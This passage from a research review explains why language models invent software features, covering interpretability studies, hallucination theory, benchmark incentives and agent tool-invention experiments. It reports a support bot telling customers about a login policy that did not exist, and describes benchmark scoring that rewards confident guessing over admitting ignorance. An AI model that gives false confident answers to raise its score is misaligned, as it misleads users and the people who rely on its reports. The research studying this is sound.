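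Wang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model which generalises well will inevitably pick up such regularities and apply them confidently to new cases. If a model only memorised its examples, it would be easy to detect when it had no answer, but the model would be useless for anything new. Generalising this way also lets a chatbot give correct instructions for hundreds of ordinary video editors that barely appear in its training data.

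## Why does the model answer instead of saying it does not know?

A category prior can explain which feature a chatbot invents, but not why it answers instead of saying that it doesn't know. Part of the reason is that language models are first trained to continue text, which often requires guessing. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. It had no information about Batkin, but sentences like this usually end with the name of a sport. When the researchers asked about Batkin's sport in a formatted conversation, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

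Models therefore guess by default, and developers teach them in later training to say when they don't know. Researchers have looked inside models to learn how this works and why it sometimes fails.

### Directions for known and unknown names

A model's internal activity at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom stands for anything a person would recognise. Concepts correspond better to directions, which are patterns across the whole list. (Interpretability papers call them "features", a word kept here for the features of products.) One way to find directions is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

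activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction at this token. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the list badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. According to the primer in *Position* (2025), the dictionary can hold more directions than the list has numbers, and these directions often match single concepts. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find, so researchers work out what a direction stands for from the text that activates it. They can check this interpretation by steering, which means adding or removing some of the direction while the model runs and seeing how the output changes.

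Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, a family of small Google models now several generations old. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for directions that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, in all four subject areas. One direction responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

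To test whether these directions affected refusals, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 chatbot 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% in every subject area, and could also make the chatbot decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it did make the chatbot invent a fact about Wilson Brown after it had previously declined to answer a question about him.

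The researchers had found both directions in the base model, before its training as a chatbot, so later training seems to have reused an existing distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names. The unknown-name direction also interfered with recall. When the researchers strengthened this direction, attention heads that extract facts about a subject attended less to the name. These heads are much like the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia.

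The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also forceful, adding a pattern about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "known" names may have been lucky guesses.

### How a familiar name overrides the default

Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the main finding in another company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a related method that also traces how directions strengthen or weaken one another. They found a group of "can't answer" directions that are active when the chatbot says it lacks information or questions the user's premise. The formatting of a conversation is enough to activate them, so the chatbot declines by default. In the Batkin question, directions for unfamiliar names strengthened this default. Directions related to sport made the chatbot more likely to name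 a sport, but their effect was weaker than that of the "can't answer" directions.

For Michael Jordan, the chatbot answered "Basketball". His name activated directions for known people and known answers, which weakened the "can't answer" group. These directions make up the known-entity signal, which becomes active when a model recognises a name and makes it less likely to abstain. When the researchers strengthened these directions in the Batkin question, the chatbot named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them in the Jordan question, it sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

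The third case was a natural hallucination. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the chatbot gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about a less famous author, Josh Batson, it said that it couldn't confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name activated several of the same directions as Jordan's, though more weakly, and these held back the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed those directions strongly enough, the chatbot declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

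So the signal showed that the name was familiar, but not that the model had the fact the user wanted. Once the model began answering, it produced something typical of the category, such as a landmark deep-learning paper for a deep-learning researcher.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found "only a part of the story". They needed very strong steering to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name directions did not make the chatbot decline to answer about Jordan. Their published examples are ones in which their method worked, and they report many others in which it didn't. The Karpathy explanation fits the evidence well, but it rests on a single hallucination, so we can't tell from it how many hallucinations arise this way.

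### A familiar product with an unfamiliar feature

None of these experiments involved software, so applying them to invented features is an extrapolation. For example, someone might ask how to open a rival program's projects in Photoshop, which can't open them. The name "Photoshop" would strongly activate the known-entity signal, which would weaken the chatbot's tendency to abstain. That signal doesn't depend on whether Photoshop can open the projects. The chatbot would then answer, and its expectations about that category of software could supply the menu path. If the question were instead about a product whose name the model had never seen, the tendency to abstain should remain strong and the chatbot should say that it doesn't know.

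Some results described earlier fit this account. When Claude Mythos 5 couldn't look up the command for an unfamiliar tool, it always said it didn't know, whereas 16 of 17 open models accepted a fictional setting for the well-known compiler rustc.

Other results fit this explanation less well. The same open models complied with most requests for fictional npm packages, although a name that doesn't exist should be unfamiliar. Familiar parts of such names might activate the signal. For example, `serde_ultra` contains the name of serde, a widely used Rust library. But "Turquoise Submarine" has familiar parts too, and Gemma 2 still treated it as unknown. Many of the open models may simply have had little training in declining requests.

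The account also suggests that the model might be most likely to invent features for products it knows only slightly. Karpathy's name activated the signal only weakly, but that was enough to stop the model from declining to answer. Similarly, the model could have seen the name Easy Data Transform often enough to recognise it but barely learned the program's commands. This is a guess, but it would explain why ChatGPT and Copilot both mixed real parts of the program with invented ones.

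### The signal tracks recall, not truth

A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), questions how much such signals can reveal. It argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is recalling a real and strong association between him and the city, but applying it to the wrong question.

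One study tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 12,293 factual questions each. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name of the question's subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on associations with the subject. In Llama, 1,406 wrong answers depended on such associations, and the other 7,381 depended much less on the name.

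Standard detection methods worked well on wrong answers that had little to do with the subject, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on wrong answers that came from real associations. A model trained to refuse learned to do so for 82% of the questions that had produced unrelated wrong answers, but only 33% of those that had produced wrong answers based on real associations.

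Some of this overlap follows from the definitions, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by how much they resembled correct ones in their use of the subject's name. They acknowledge this for the blocking experiment and cite other measurements that agree with its results. For example, the model's activity at the subject's name was about as strong for association-driven errors as for correct answers, and up to 5% weaker for the other errors.

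The finding is consistent with the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe, and it suggests that the Karpathy error is one case of a general problem. If this extends to software, the model would represent an invented feature of a famous program much like a remembered one, so neither abstention training nor an internal detector would catch it easily. Llama was still more accurate on famous subjects overall, correctly answering 52% of questions about the most popular subjects, compared with 5% for the least popular. Even for the most popular subjects, association-driven errors made up 14% of all answers and the more detectable errors 34%.

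Models contain some information about likely errors beyond whether a name is familiar. In an earlier Gemma chatbot, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was more active just before wrong answers than before correct ones. It also responded to phrases in ordinary text such as "remains under investigation". As an error detector, it scored about 0.73 on the scale above, which is useful but far from reliable. *HalluSAE* (2026) has since linked specific directions to different kinds of mistake, such as substituting one number or name for another. This supports the general method but does not repeat the experiments on known names.

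*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a general direction in a sparse autoencoder can develop gaps when more specialised directions take over some of its cases. For instance, a direction for numbers may stop responding to dates once a separate direction for dates appears. A known-name direction that works for films and cities might likewise fail to respond to software products, so researchers would need to check that it covers them.

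### Why pretraining produces guesses

The circuit shows how a chatbot's training can hold back a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why models guess in the first place. Its central idea is that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a threshold, set at one divided by the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

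generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes freely. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions with a simple rescaling.

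The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to errors in its writing. If it labels an error valid, it must give that error a fair amount of probability, so it will sometimes produce it. If it labels a valid statement invalid, it gives that statement too little probability, and the missing probability goes to other statements, mostly errors when errors far outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

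The theorem is strongest for facts like birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Menu paths are similar, because a command usually has one correct location and many plausible wrong ones. But whether an editor can generate captions is a yes-or-no question, with only one wrong answer for each right one, so the subtracted fraction is so large that the formula gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. With two choices, the model's error rate must be at least the misclassification rate of the best classifier that a model of its type could provide.

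"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from one another. For these, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

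A small program's only help page is full of details that appear once, so the theorem gives a reason to expect errors about it. However, software features follow patterns, so a model that guesses File > Import will often be right. The theorem applies best to arbitrary details, such as the exact name of a parameter. For typical features, what the model has learned about similar programs should make errors rarer than the theorem implies.

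### Is guessing inevitable?

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory had no independent notion of truth, because it defined a "fact" as anything the training documents could contain. By that definition, the OpenCage phone lookup would count as a fact if the false YouTube tutorials about it were in the training data, and a real but undocumented menu item would count as a hallucination.

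The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors, but its theorems assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The theorems therefore don't describe a model that copies a false tutorial. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to make hallucination worse, so they argue that their lower limits should still be useful. They list copied errors as a separate cause of hallucination.

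Kalai and colleagues say the theorems cover only calibrated base models, so they don't imply that every chatbot must hallucinate. A system that looked up a fixed set of answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be useless for most questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Since abstention is possible in principle, the remaining question is why later training doesn't produce enough of it.

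### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know".

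One of the nine is SWE-bench, which gives models real software problems and checks whether their fixes pass a set of tests. A fix that calls an invented function fails, but so does an honest statement that the model can't solve the problem. The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations with users and is closer to a question about a software menu. Its ten-point scale gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than inventing a menu item.

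Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The little-known video editor from the previous section makes a good test case. A model that reasoned perfectly would be about 84% sure that the editor could generate captions, and 42% sure of an answer that also named the menu. The table gives its expected score for each answer, using unrounded probabilities.

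| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | "It has captions" | The same answer with a menu path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.38 | −1.31 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.56 | −4.78 |

With ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the model should give both answers. At a threshold of 50%, it should say that the editor has captions but not name a menu, and at 90% it should abstain altogether. (The 2025 paper lists a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the later version.)

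The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and adds experiments. In February 2026 the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, each of which stated the scoring rule. The models abstained more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. When the rule was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for an error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

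The researchers also showed how ordinary marking can make an improvement look like a setback. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. But under marking that deducted one point per error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 because it made far fewer errors.

### How far do the incentives explain it?

The calculation is correct, and the survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive is real, but not how strongly it affects the models that companies release. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose its training data and design. This is plausible, but they didn't compare a model trained under ordinary marking with one trained under penalties for errors.

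A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that a model can be trained to abstain more often despite the incentive to guess. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but its errors fell to 20.8% because it abstained on most of the rest. OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy, and the company's published guidelines for its models rank a wrong answer below no answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, which would also be hard to explain if training rewarded only guesses. Benchmarks probably make abstention rarer than it should be, but developers clearly have other goals, and some train their models to abstain anyway.

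According to OpenAI's summary, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, so even better models will sometimes need to abstain. This argument is weaker for software than for birthdays, because a person can usually check whether a program has a menu item by opening the program. A model able to do the same would need to abstain far less often. The argument still applies to a chatbot working from its weights alone.

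The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users seldom state a confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Someone looking for a captions command loses a few minutes if the chatbot is wrong, and may well prefer a guess with an 84% chance of being right to no answer. Someone about to buy the editor for its captions has more to lose. The paper also acknowledges that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers, which would often suit the captions question best. But a hedge has to change the rest of the answer, which does not happen in hedged compliance.

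The theory also has trouble explaining why models get some frequently mentioned facts wrong. The paper itself gives the example of published articles, which authors and journals usually mention many times. It suggests that neural networks may store such facts less well than a database does. This may be right, but it is much less specific than the explanation for facts seen once.

### Remembering that one has learned something

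In *Knowledge and memory*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude about a library for Ruby, a programming language, and getting three nonexistent methods in a row. (A method is a function that belongs to a particular kind of object.) Sloan would have guessed exactly the same names, and he thinks most Ruby programmers would too. The difference he noticed is that he would have known he was guessing, because he had no memory of ever learning them.

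Sloan says he can feel how solid a piece of knowledge is, even when he can't recall where he learned it. He thinks language models lack this kind of memory because they have no experiences that build on one another. He compares their weights to DNA, which is inherited rather than learned through living. He expects hallucination to remain a huge problem until some new kind of model lives in the world.

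His account is one person's introspection, and people can also feel sure of things they never learned. But it draws a useful distinction between not having learned a method and the method not existing. He had no memory of the methods, so he knew he hadn't learned them, and that was enough reason to look them up. A chatbot could abstain in the same way, without working out whether a feature's absence from the manual means the product lacks it.

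There is good evidence that models have some signal of what they don't know. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, 43% of the answers it gave were right. The *Nature* researchers also ran it with an instruction to make its best guess whenever it was unsure. It then answered nearly every question, and its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, which means only about 9% of the extra answers were right. These figures are rough because they come from separate runs, but a model with no signal of what it didn't know could not have chosen so well which questions to answer.

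*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) tested something closer to Sloan's memory. The researchers had models memorise diary entries by different people, then asked for all the entries by one person. A model that couldn't tell how much it had learned would stop too early or make up more entries. Large enough models recalled about the right amount. Diaries are a simpler case than a Ruby library, because each entry is a separate document with a known author. A library's methods are scattered through code and tutorials, alongside thousands of similar names from other libraries.

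Such signals also don't always affect the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal activity distinguished them from known ones. The code models that invented packages could often identify the false names when asked about them separately. Sloan is therefore probably wrong that models have nothing like his sense of having learned something, but right that no such sense guides their answers as dependably as his does.

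Models are also worst at checking their own answers on subjects they know least about. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught a larger share of false statements on the kinds of fact they knew more about. If that holds for software, a chatbot asked to check its own answer will be less likely to notice that it guessed a command when the question is about an obscure video editor.

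## Does this failure differ from other invented facts?

Most experiments on recall and abstention used questions about people, places and publications. Their results explain invented features only if a model invents a menu item much as it invents a birthplace or a reference. How similar the two are depends on how much the model knows about the subject, whether the user asks if something exists or only asks for a missing detail, how typical the false answer is, and whether the model can build a believable name by following a rule.

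### Birthplaces, references and a login policy

An invented biography has the least in common with an invented feature. Cheang and colleagues give the example of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model might complete with "Portland". The model has no information about Johnston, but everyone was born somewhere, so the question has a right answer. Many cities are possible and none is especially likely. The model can answer with the name of a real city instead of making one up.

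If a video editor can't open a rival's projects, any menu path the model gives for opening them is wrong, and the only correct reply is that the command doesn't exist. The model can also make up a plausible name for the command by following the usual pattern of a verb and an object. "Import Project", for example, would look right in almost any editor.

A request for a reference can be a question about a detail or about existence. Someone who asks for a paper by a well-known researcher is asking for a detail, because the researcher has certainly written some. The Karpathy error was of this kind, and the model answered with a real paper by other people. Someone who asks for a paper that proves a particular claim is asking about existence, because such a paper may not exist. This second kind of request is the most similar to a question about a missing menu item. References also follow strict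 rules about authors, titles, journals and years, so a model can assemble a false one that looks right in every part.

The fourth case is an invented company policy. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that a support bot called Sam told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and told customers they could use several machines, but some had already reported cancelling.

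The real cause was a bug that could create unwanted login sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register. The company fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the problem and began labelling AI-written support emails.

Sam's rule is nearly an invented feature, since software would have to enforce a one-device limit. It also fits a common pattern, because many subscriptions limit devices. But the customers had seen the product behave as if the rule existed, so a human agent who hadn't heard about the bug might have guessed the same thing, whereas nothing Soundslice did suggested that it could import ASCII tablature. Truell mentioned that Cursor's settings included a list of active sessions, which would be odd if each customer could use only one device. None of these accounts explains what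 documentation the bot had.

The table compares typical examples of the four.

| Invention | Does the model know the subject? | What does the user want? | Is there a typical answer? | Can the model build the name by rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a real product | Often, at least by name | To use something that may not exist | Yes, if similar products have it | Yes |
| Reference for a claim | Usually knows the topic | A source that may not exist | Yes | Yes |
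| Birthplace of an unknown person | No | A missing detail | Many, each unlikely | No need |
| Cursor's login policy | Probably | An explanation for a real problem | Yes | No need |

### The case for a single mechanism

On one view, the same mechanism produces all four inventions, only the inputs differ, and nothing about the mechanism is specific to software. The name of the subject and the wording of the question each make particular answers more likely, and a familiar name also makes the model less likely to abstain. An unknown person's name makes many cities slightly more likely, while a well-known editing program and a common command make one menu path much more likely.

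Two effects seen in other invented facts may also explain invented software features. Familiar names have led models to give false references, and typical answers have led them to place made-up buildings in real countries. If these effects are enough to produce an invented feature, there is no reason to propose a third.

The best experimental support comes from tests of whether models invent tools. An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a calculator or a weather service, which its developer lists in the prompt. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools and wrote requests that no model could satisfy without them. In one test, the prompt listed no tools but the user asked for one by name, planting the premise that it was available. In the other, the prompt listed only an irrelevant tool. A model failed if it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

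Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, failed 34.8% of the time when given no tools and 54.7% when given an irrelevant one. After researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before using tools, the rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. Both rates also rose when they trained the model only on school maths problems, which involve no tools. The researchers conclude that rewarding confident reasoning teaches a general habit of filling gaps with plausible content.

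The maths result is good evidence that the tendency to invent tools isn't specific to tools. If a single mechanism is responsible, the same training should also produce more false references and birthplaces, but Yin and colleagues didn't check whether it did.

The researchers blame the reasoning, because similar training without a reasoning step raised the first rate only to 41.4%. But the model that reasoned also learned its training task much better (a final reward of 0.45, compared with 0.28), so it may simply have changed more. Switching reasoning on and off in a finished model avoids this problem. In Qwen3 8B, switching it on raised the failure rate only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tools, but from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool.

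### The case for a separate failure

On the other view, invented features are a distinct failure because they combine three conditions: the subject is familiar, the question is whether something exists, and a model can build the name by following a rule.

The strongest evidence is on familiar subjects, and comes from the refusal training that Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B. When they trained it only on wrong answers that relied little on the subject's name, it learned to refuse most new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of the questions where a real association had misled it, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly. The training therefore did not teach the model to distinguish association-driven errors from correct answers. When they trained it on the association-driven errors instead, it refused only 23.5% of the other kind.

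If a single mechanism produced every invention, training against one kind should have helped more with the other. But both kinds include errors about software. An invented feature of Photoshop is the same kind of error as the Karpathy one, while an invented feature of a program that was not in the model's training data is the same kind as an invented birthplace for Brenda Johnston. The case for treating invented software features as a separate failure therefore has to rest mainly on the existence and names of features.

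Inventing a feature differs from getting a real fact wrong because better recall doesn't automatically prevent it. A model that learns more about a person becomes more likely to name the right birthplace, but it can learn more about an editing program without ever reading that a command is missing, so it has to infer this from what the documentation leaves out. This may be one reason why larger models improved less on plausible nonexistent things than on theoretical impossibilities.

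Invented features are harder to notice when their names follow a naming rule. Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3, the best model in their study, how to clean up users' HTML with `@secure-io/sanitize`, a package that doesn't exist. On npm, the part of a name after the @ sign identifies the package's owner. The model described the package as a lightweight library from Microsoft's "secure-io scope" and gave an install command and a set of options. It correctly treated `secure-io` as the owner's part of the name, and it named a reputable company as the owner, which takes away a developer's main reason to check.

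Rules might also make a model more confident. Cheang and colleagues found that when a model's wrong answer had little to do with the subject, the model had spread its probability over many possible answers, such as different names for somebody's father. Menu paths may be different. If nearly every editor puts Import under File, a model could give that path a high probability even for an editor it has learned nothing about. Such confidence without knowledge should be less common with birthplaces. Nobody seems to have measured this for software.

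### A test that would separate the two views

Cheang and colleagues' refusal training suggests a test, but it would need to use subjects equally familiar to the model. Researchers could choose a well-known video editor and collect two sets of questions that a model answers wrongly with similar confidence. One set would ask where to find real commands, and the other would ask how to use commands that the editor lacks. The researchers would train the model to decline to answer only the first set, while keeping its correct answers about other commands.

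If a single mechanism produces both errors, the model should also start to abstain on the missing commands, about as often as on new questions from the first set. If invented features are a separate failure, it should keep inventing them. Partial transfer is the most likely result, because a familiar name probably discourages abstention in both sets, but only the first set's questions have a correct menu path that the model could have learned.

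The test would also need to measure how often the model refused questions it used to answer correctly. Otherwise a model that had merely become more cautious about everything would look as if it had learned something general.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

A model can also give a false answer when it has learned the right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these errors from ignorance in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every trivia question six times, and counted it as knowing the fact if all six answers were right and as ignorant if none was. Then they changed the prompt and asked each model the questions it knew again.

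Even harmless changes to the prompt caused errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be factual and precise. With instructions like this, the models got 4% to 12% of the questions they knew the answers to wrong. When the prompt first included three other questions with wrong answers, they got 11% to 24% wrong.

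The researchers then added another instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and prompt, but only 1% to 3% of the errors due to ignorance. The difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had selected the known questions on the basis that the models answered them correctly with another prompt. Almost any change of wording might therefore have restored some of those answers.

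*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), is harder to explain this way because it changed the models' internal activity instead of the wording. This steering reduced errors by up to 22% on questions whose answers the models knew, and errors due to ignorance by less than 8%. The models also made some errors with high certainty on questions they could answer correctly, so low confidence isn't a reliable sign of this kind of failure.

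Models probably invent some things despite having the knowledge to avoid the error, as with the package names they could recognise as false when asked directly. With an obscure video editor, the model more likely doesn't know which features exist. To use the six-answer method on missing features, researchers would need to mix in real features and require the model to recognise those too. Otherwise, a model that answered no to every question would appear to know that each feature was missing.

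### Looking inside a web agent

No published study appears to have examined a model's internals while it invents a feature of a real product, such as a menu item, function or package. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies web agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites and sometimes try to use a button or box that the page doesn't have.

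The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites in 300 episodes of up to ten steps each. At every step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page and said in capital letters not to choose anything else. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. In one episode, an agent meant to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer, tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, when it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

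The correct information was in the prompt, so ignorance can't be the whole cause. The researchers counted any action that used an element missing from the list, so the rate may include some that weren't inventions, such as when the agent miscopied an element's long code name. But in the most common pattern, the agent tried to use elements such as Search, Explore or Find, which look much more like guesses about what a website should have than copying errors.

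Shopping sites typically have a search box, so a category prior is a good explanation for inventing one. The task may also matter, as it may have with Soundslice, because someone looking for a particular car would want to search for it.

The researchers also examined which words the model favoured in its middle and later layers. When the agent invented an element, the later layers converged on words such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". One late layer often favoured the Chinese word for "search" before the next layers switched to English. The model apparently represented the idea of searching before it selected a label for the element.

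One experiment comes close to removing a feature from a product. The researchers took the valid action the agent had chosen, deleted it from the list, and ran the step again. The agent invented an action in 38% of cases. The researchers consider the method a failure because they had hoped to trigger inventions reliably in order to study them. The result is still useful evidence that a missing option can cause an invention, although in most cases it didn't.

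### Predicting and correcting the inventions

Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether an agent's next action would be an invention. Before the agent had written anything, the probe scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe might have been detecting pages with no obvious next step, where inventions are more likely, so the score doesn't prove that the agent had already committed to an invention.

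Steering gives better evidence of cause. At three points in the text, the researchers pushed the model's activity in the direction that the probe associated with valid actions. The table shows the best result for each point.

| Where the researchers steered | Inventions that became valid | Valid actions that became inventions |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the part that identifies the element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
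| Start of the element's name | 46.3% | 10.1% |

Steering worked best after the agent had begun to write its action, so the 85% result doesn't show that researchers can correct an invention as soon as the probe predicts it. The percentages also match a test on only 41 inventions, 35 of which became valid. If the rates held for all of the agent's actions, inventions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5% of actions, and steering would have caused about half of the remaining inventions. To count as corrected, an action only had to be on the list, so it might still have been useless.

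The direction's effect also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the same steering corrected 58.1% of the inventions. A direction that represented invention in general should have been less sensitive to formatting.

The researchers found no compact circuit for the failure. Disrupting single components made the agent produce invalid actions, but these were mostly garbled code rather than plausible search boxes. The best adjustment to several components at once corrected only 8.9% of the inventions. The researchers also found no interpretable direction for the failure using a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text. They applied it to only one layer, so they could have missed something like the known-entity signal elsewhere in the model.

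Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of the same Qwen model they had trained on maths. A classifier could distinguish correct responses from invented tools about 64% of the time using the running total in the later layers, but did little better than chance using the output of individual attention or MLP components. This suggests that many small contributions build up to an invention. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports higher accuracy, from 72.7% to 86.4%, in detecting hallucinated tool calls. But its labels came from comparing calls with reference answers, so a poor choice of a real tool could count as a hallucination.

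These results make it unlikely that a single switch, such as familiarity with a name, controls every invention. They don't show which of the two views is right, because a single mechanism can have many parts and neither team tested the same model on false references or biographies. An agent choosing from a list also differs from a chatbot that has no list and answers from its weights.

### Wrong code and invented code

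Research on code correctness might seem more relevant because it uses real programming tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) adapted the method that Ferrando and colleagues used to find directions for known and unknown names. They gave Gemma 2 2B short Python problems, tested its solutions, and looked for directions that distinguished correct from incorrect code.

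One direction scored only about 0.6 at predicting incorrect code, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines the share of errors that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right, and 1 is perfect. The direction found 98.5% of the incorrect programs, but 30% of its warnings were false. If about 70% of the model's programs were wrong, which fits these figures, a detector that flagged every program would have about the same F1 score.

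Steering along another direction fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Removing this direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. After the removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may affect whether the model writes code more than whether the code is correct.

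The study also can't separate inventions from other errors, because it counted any program that failed a test as incorrect. A sorting function with a wrong boundary and a program that imports a nonexistent module would both have counted as incorrect.

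## What reduces invented features, and what does it cost?

Steering corrected some of the web agent's inventions, but it requires access to a model's internal activity, which most users and software companies don't have. They can more easily check the names in an answer, give the model documentation to read first, or tell it to abstain when it is unsure. A company can also change its own product or documentation so that fewer of the model's guesses are wrong.

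### Checking code without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, works out what kind of value each variable holds and flags calls that don't fit a library's definitions. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on Python code that six models wrote for three sets of tasks. They also built a grammar, a set of rules for valid code, from the descriptions that programmers write inside libraries.

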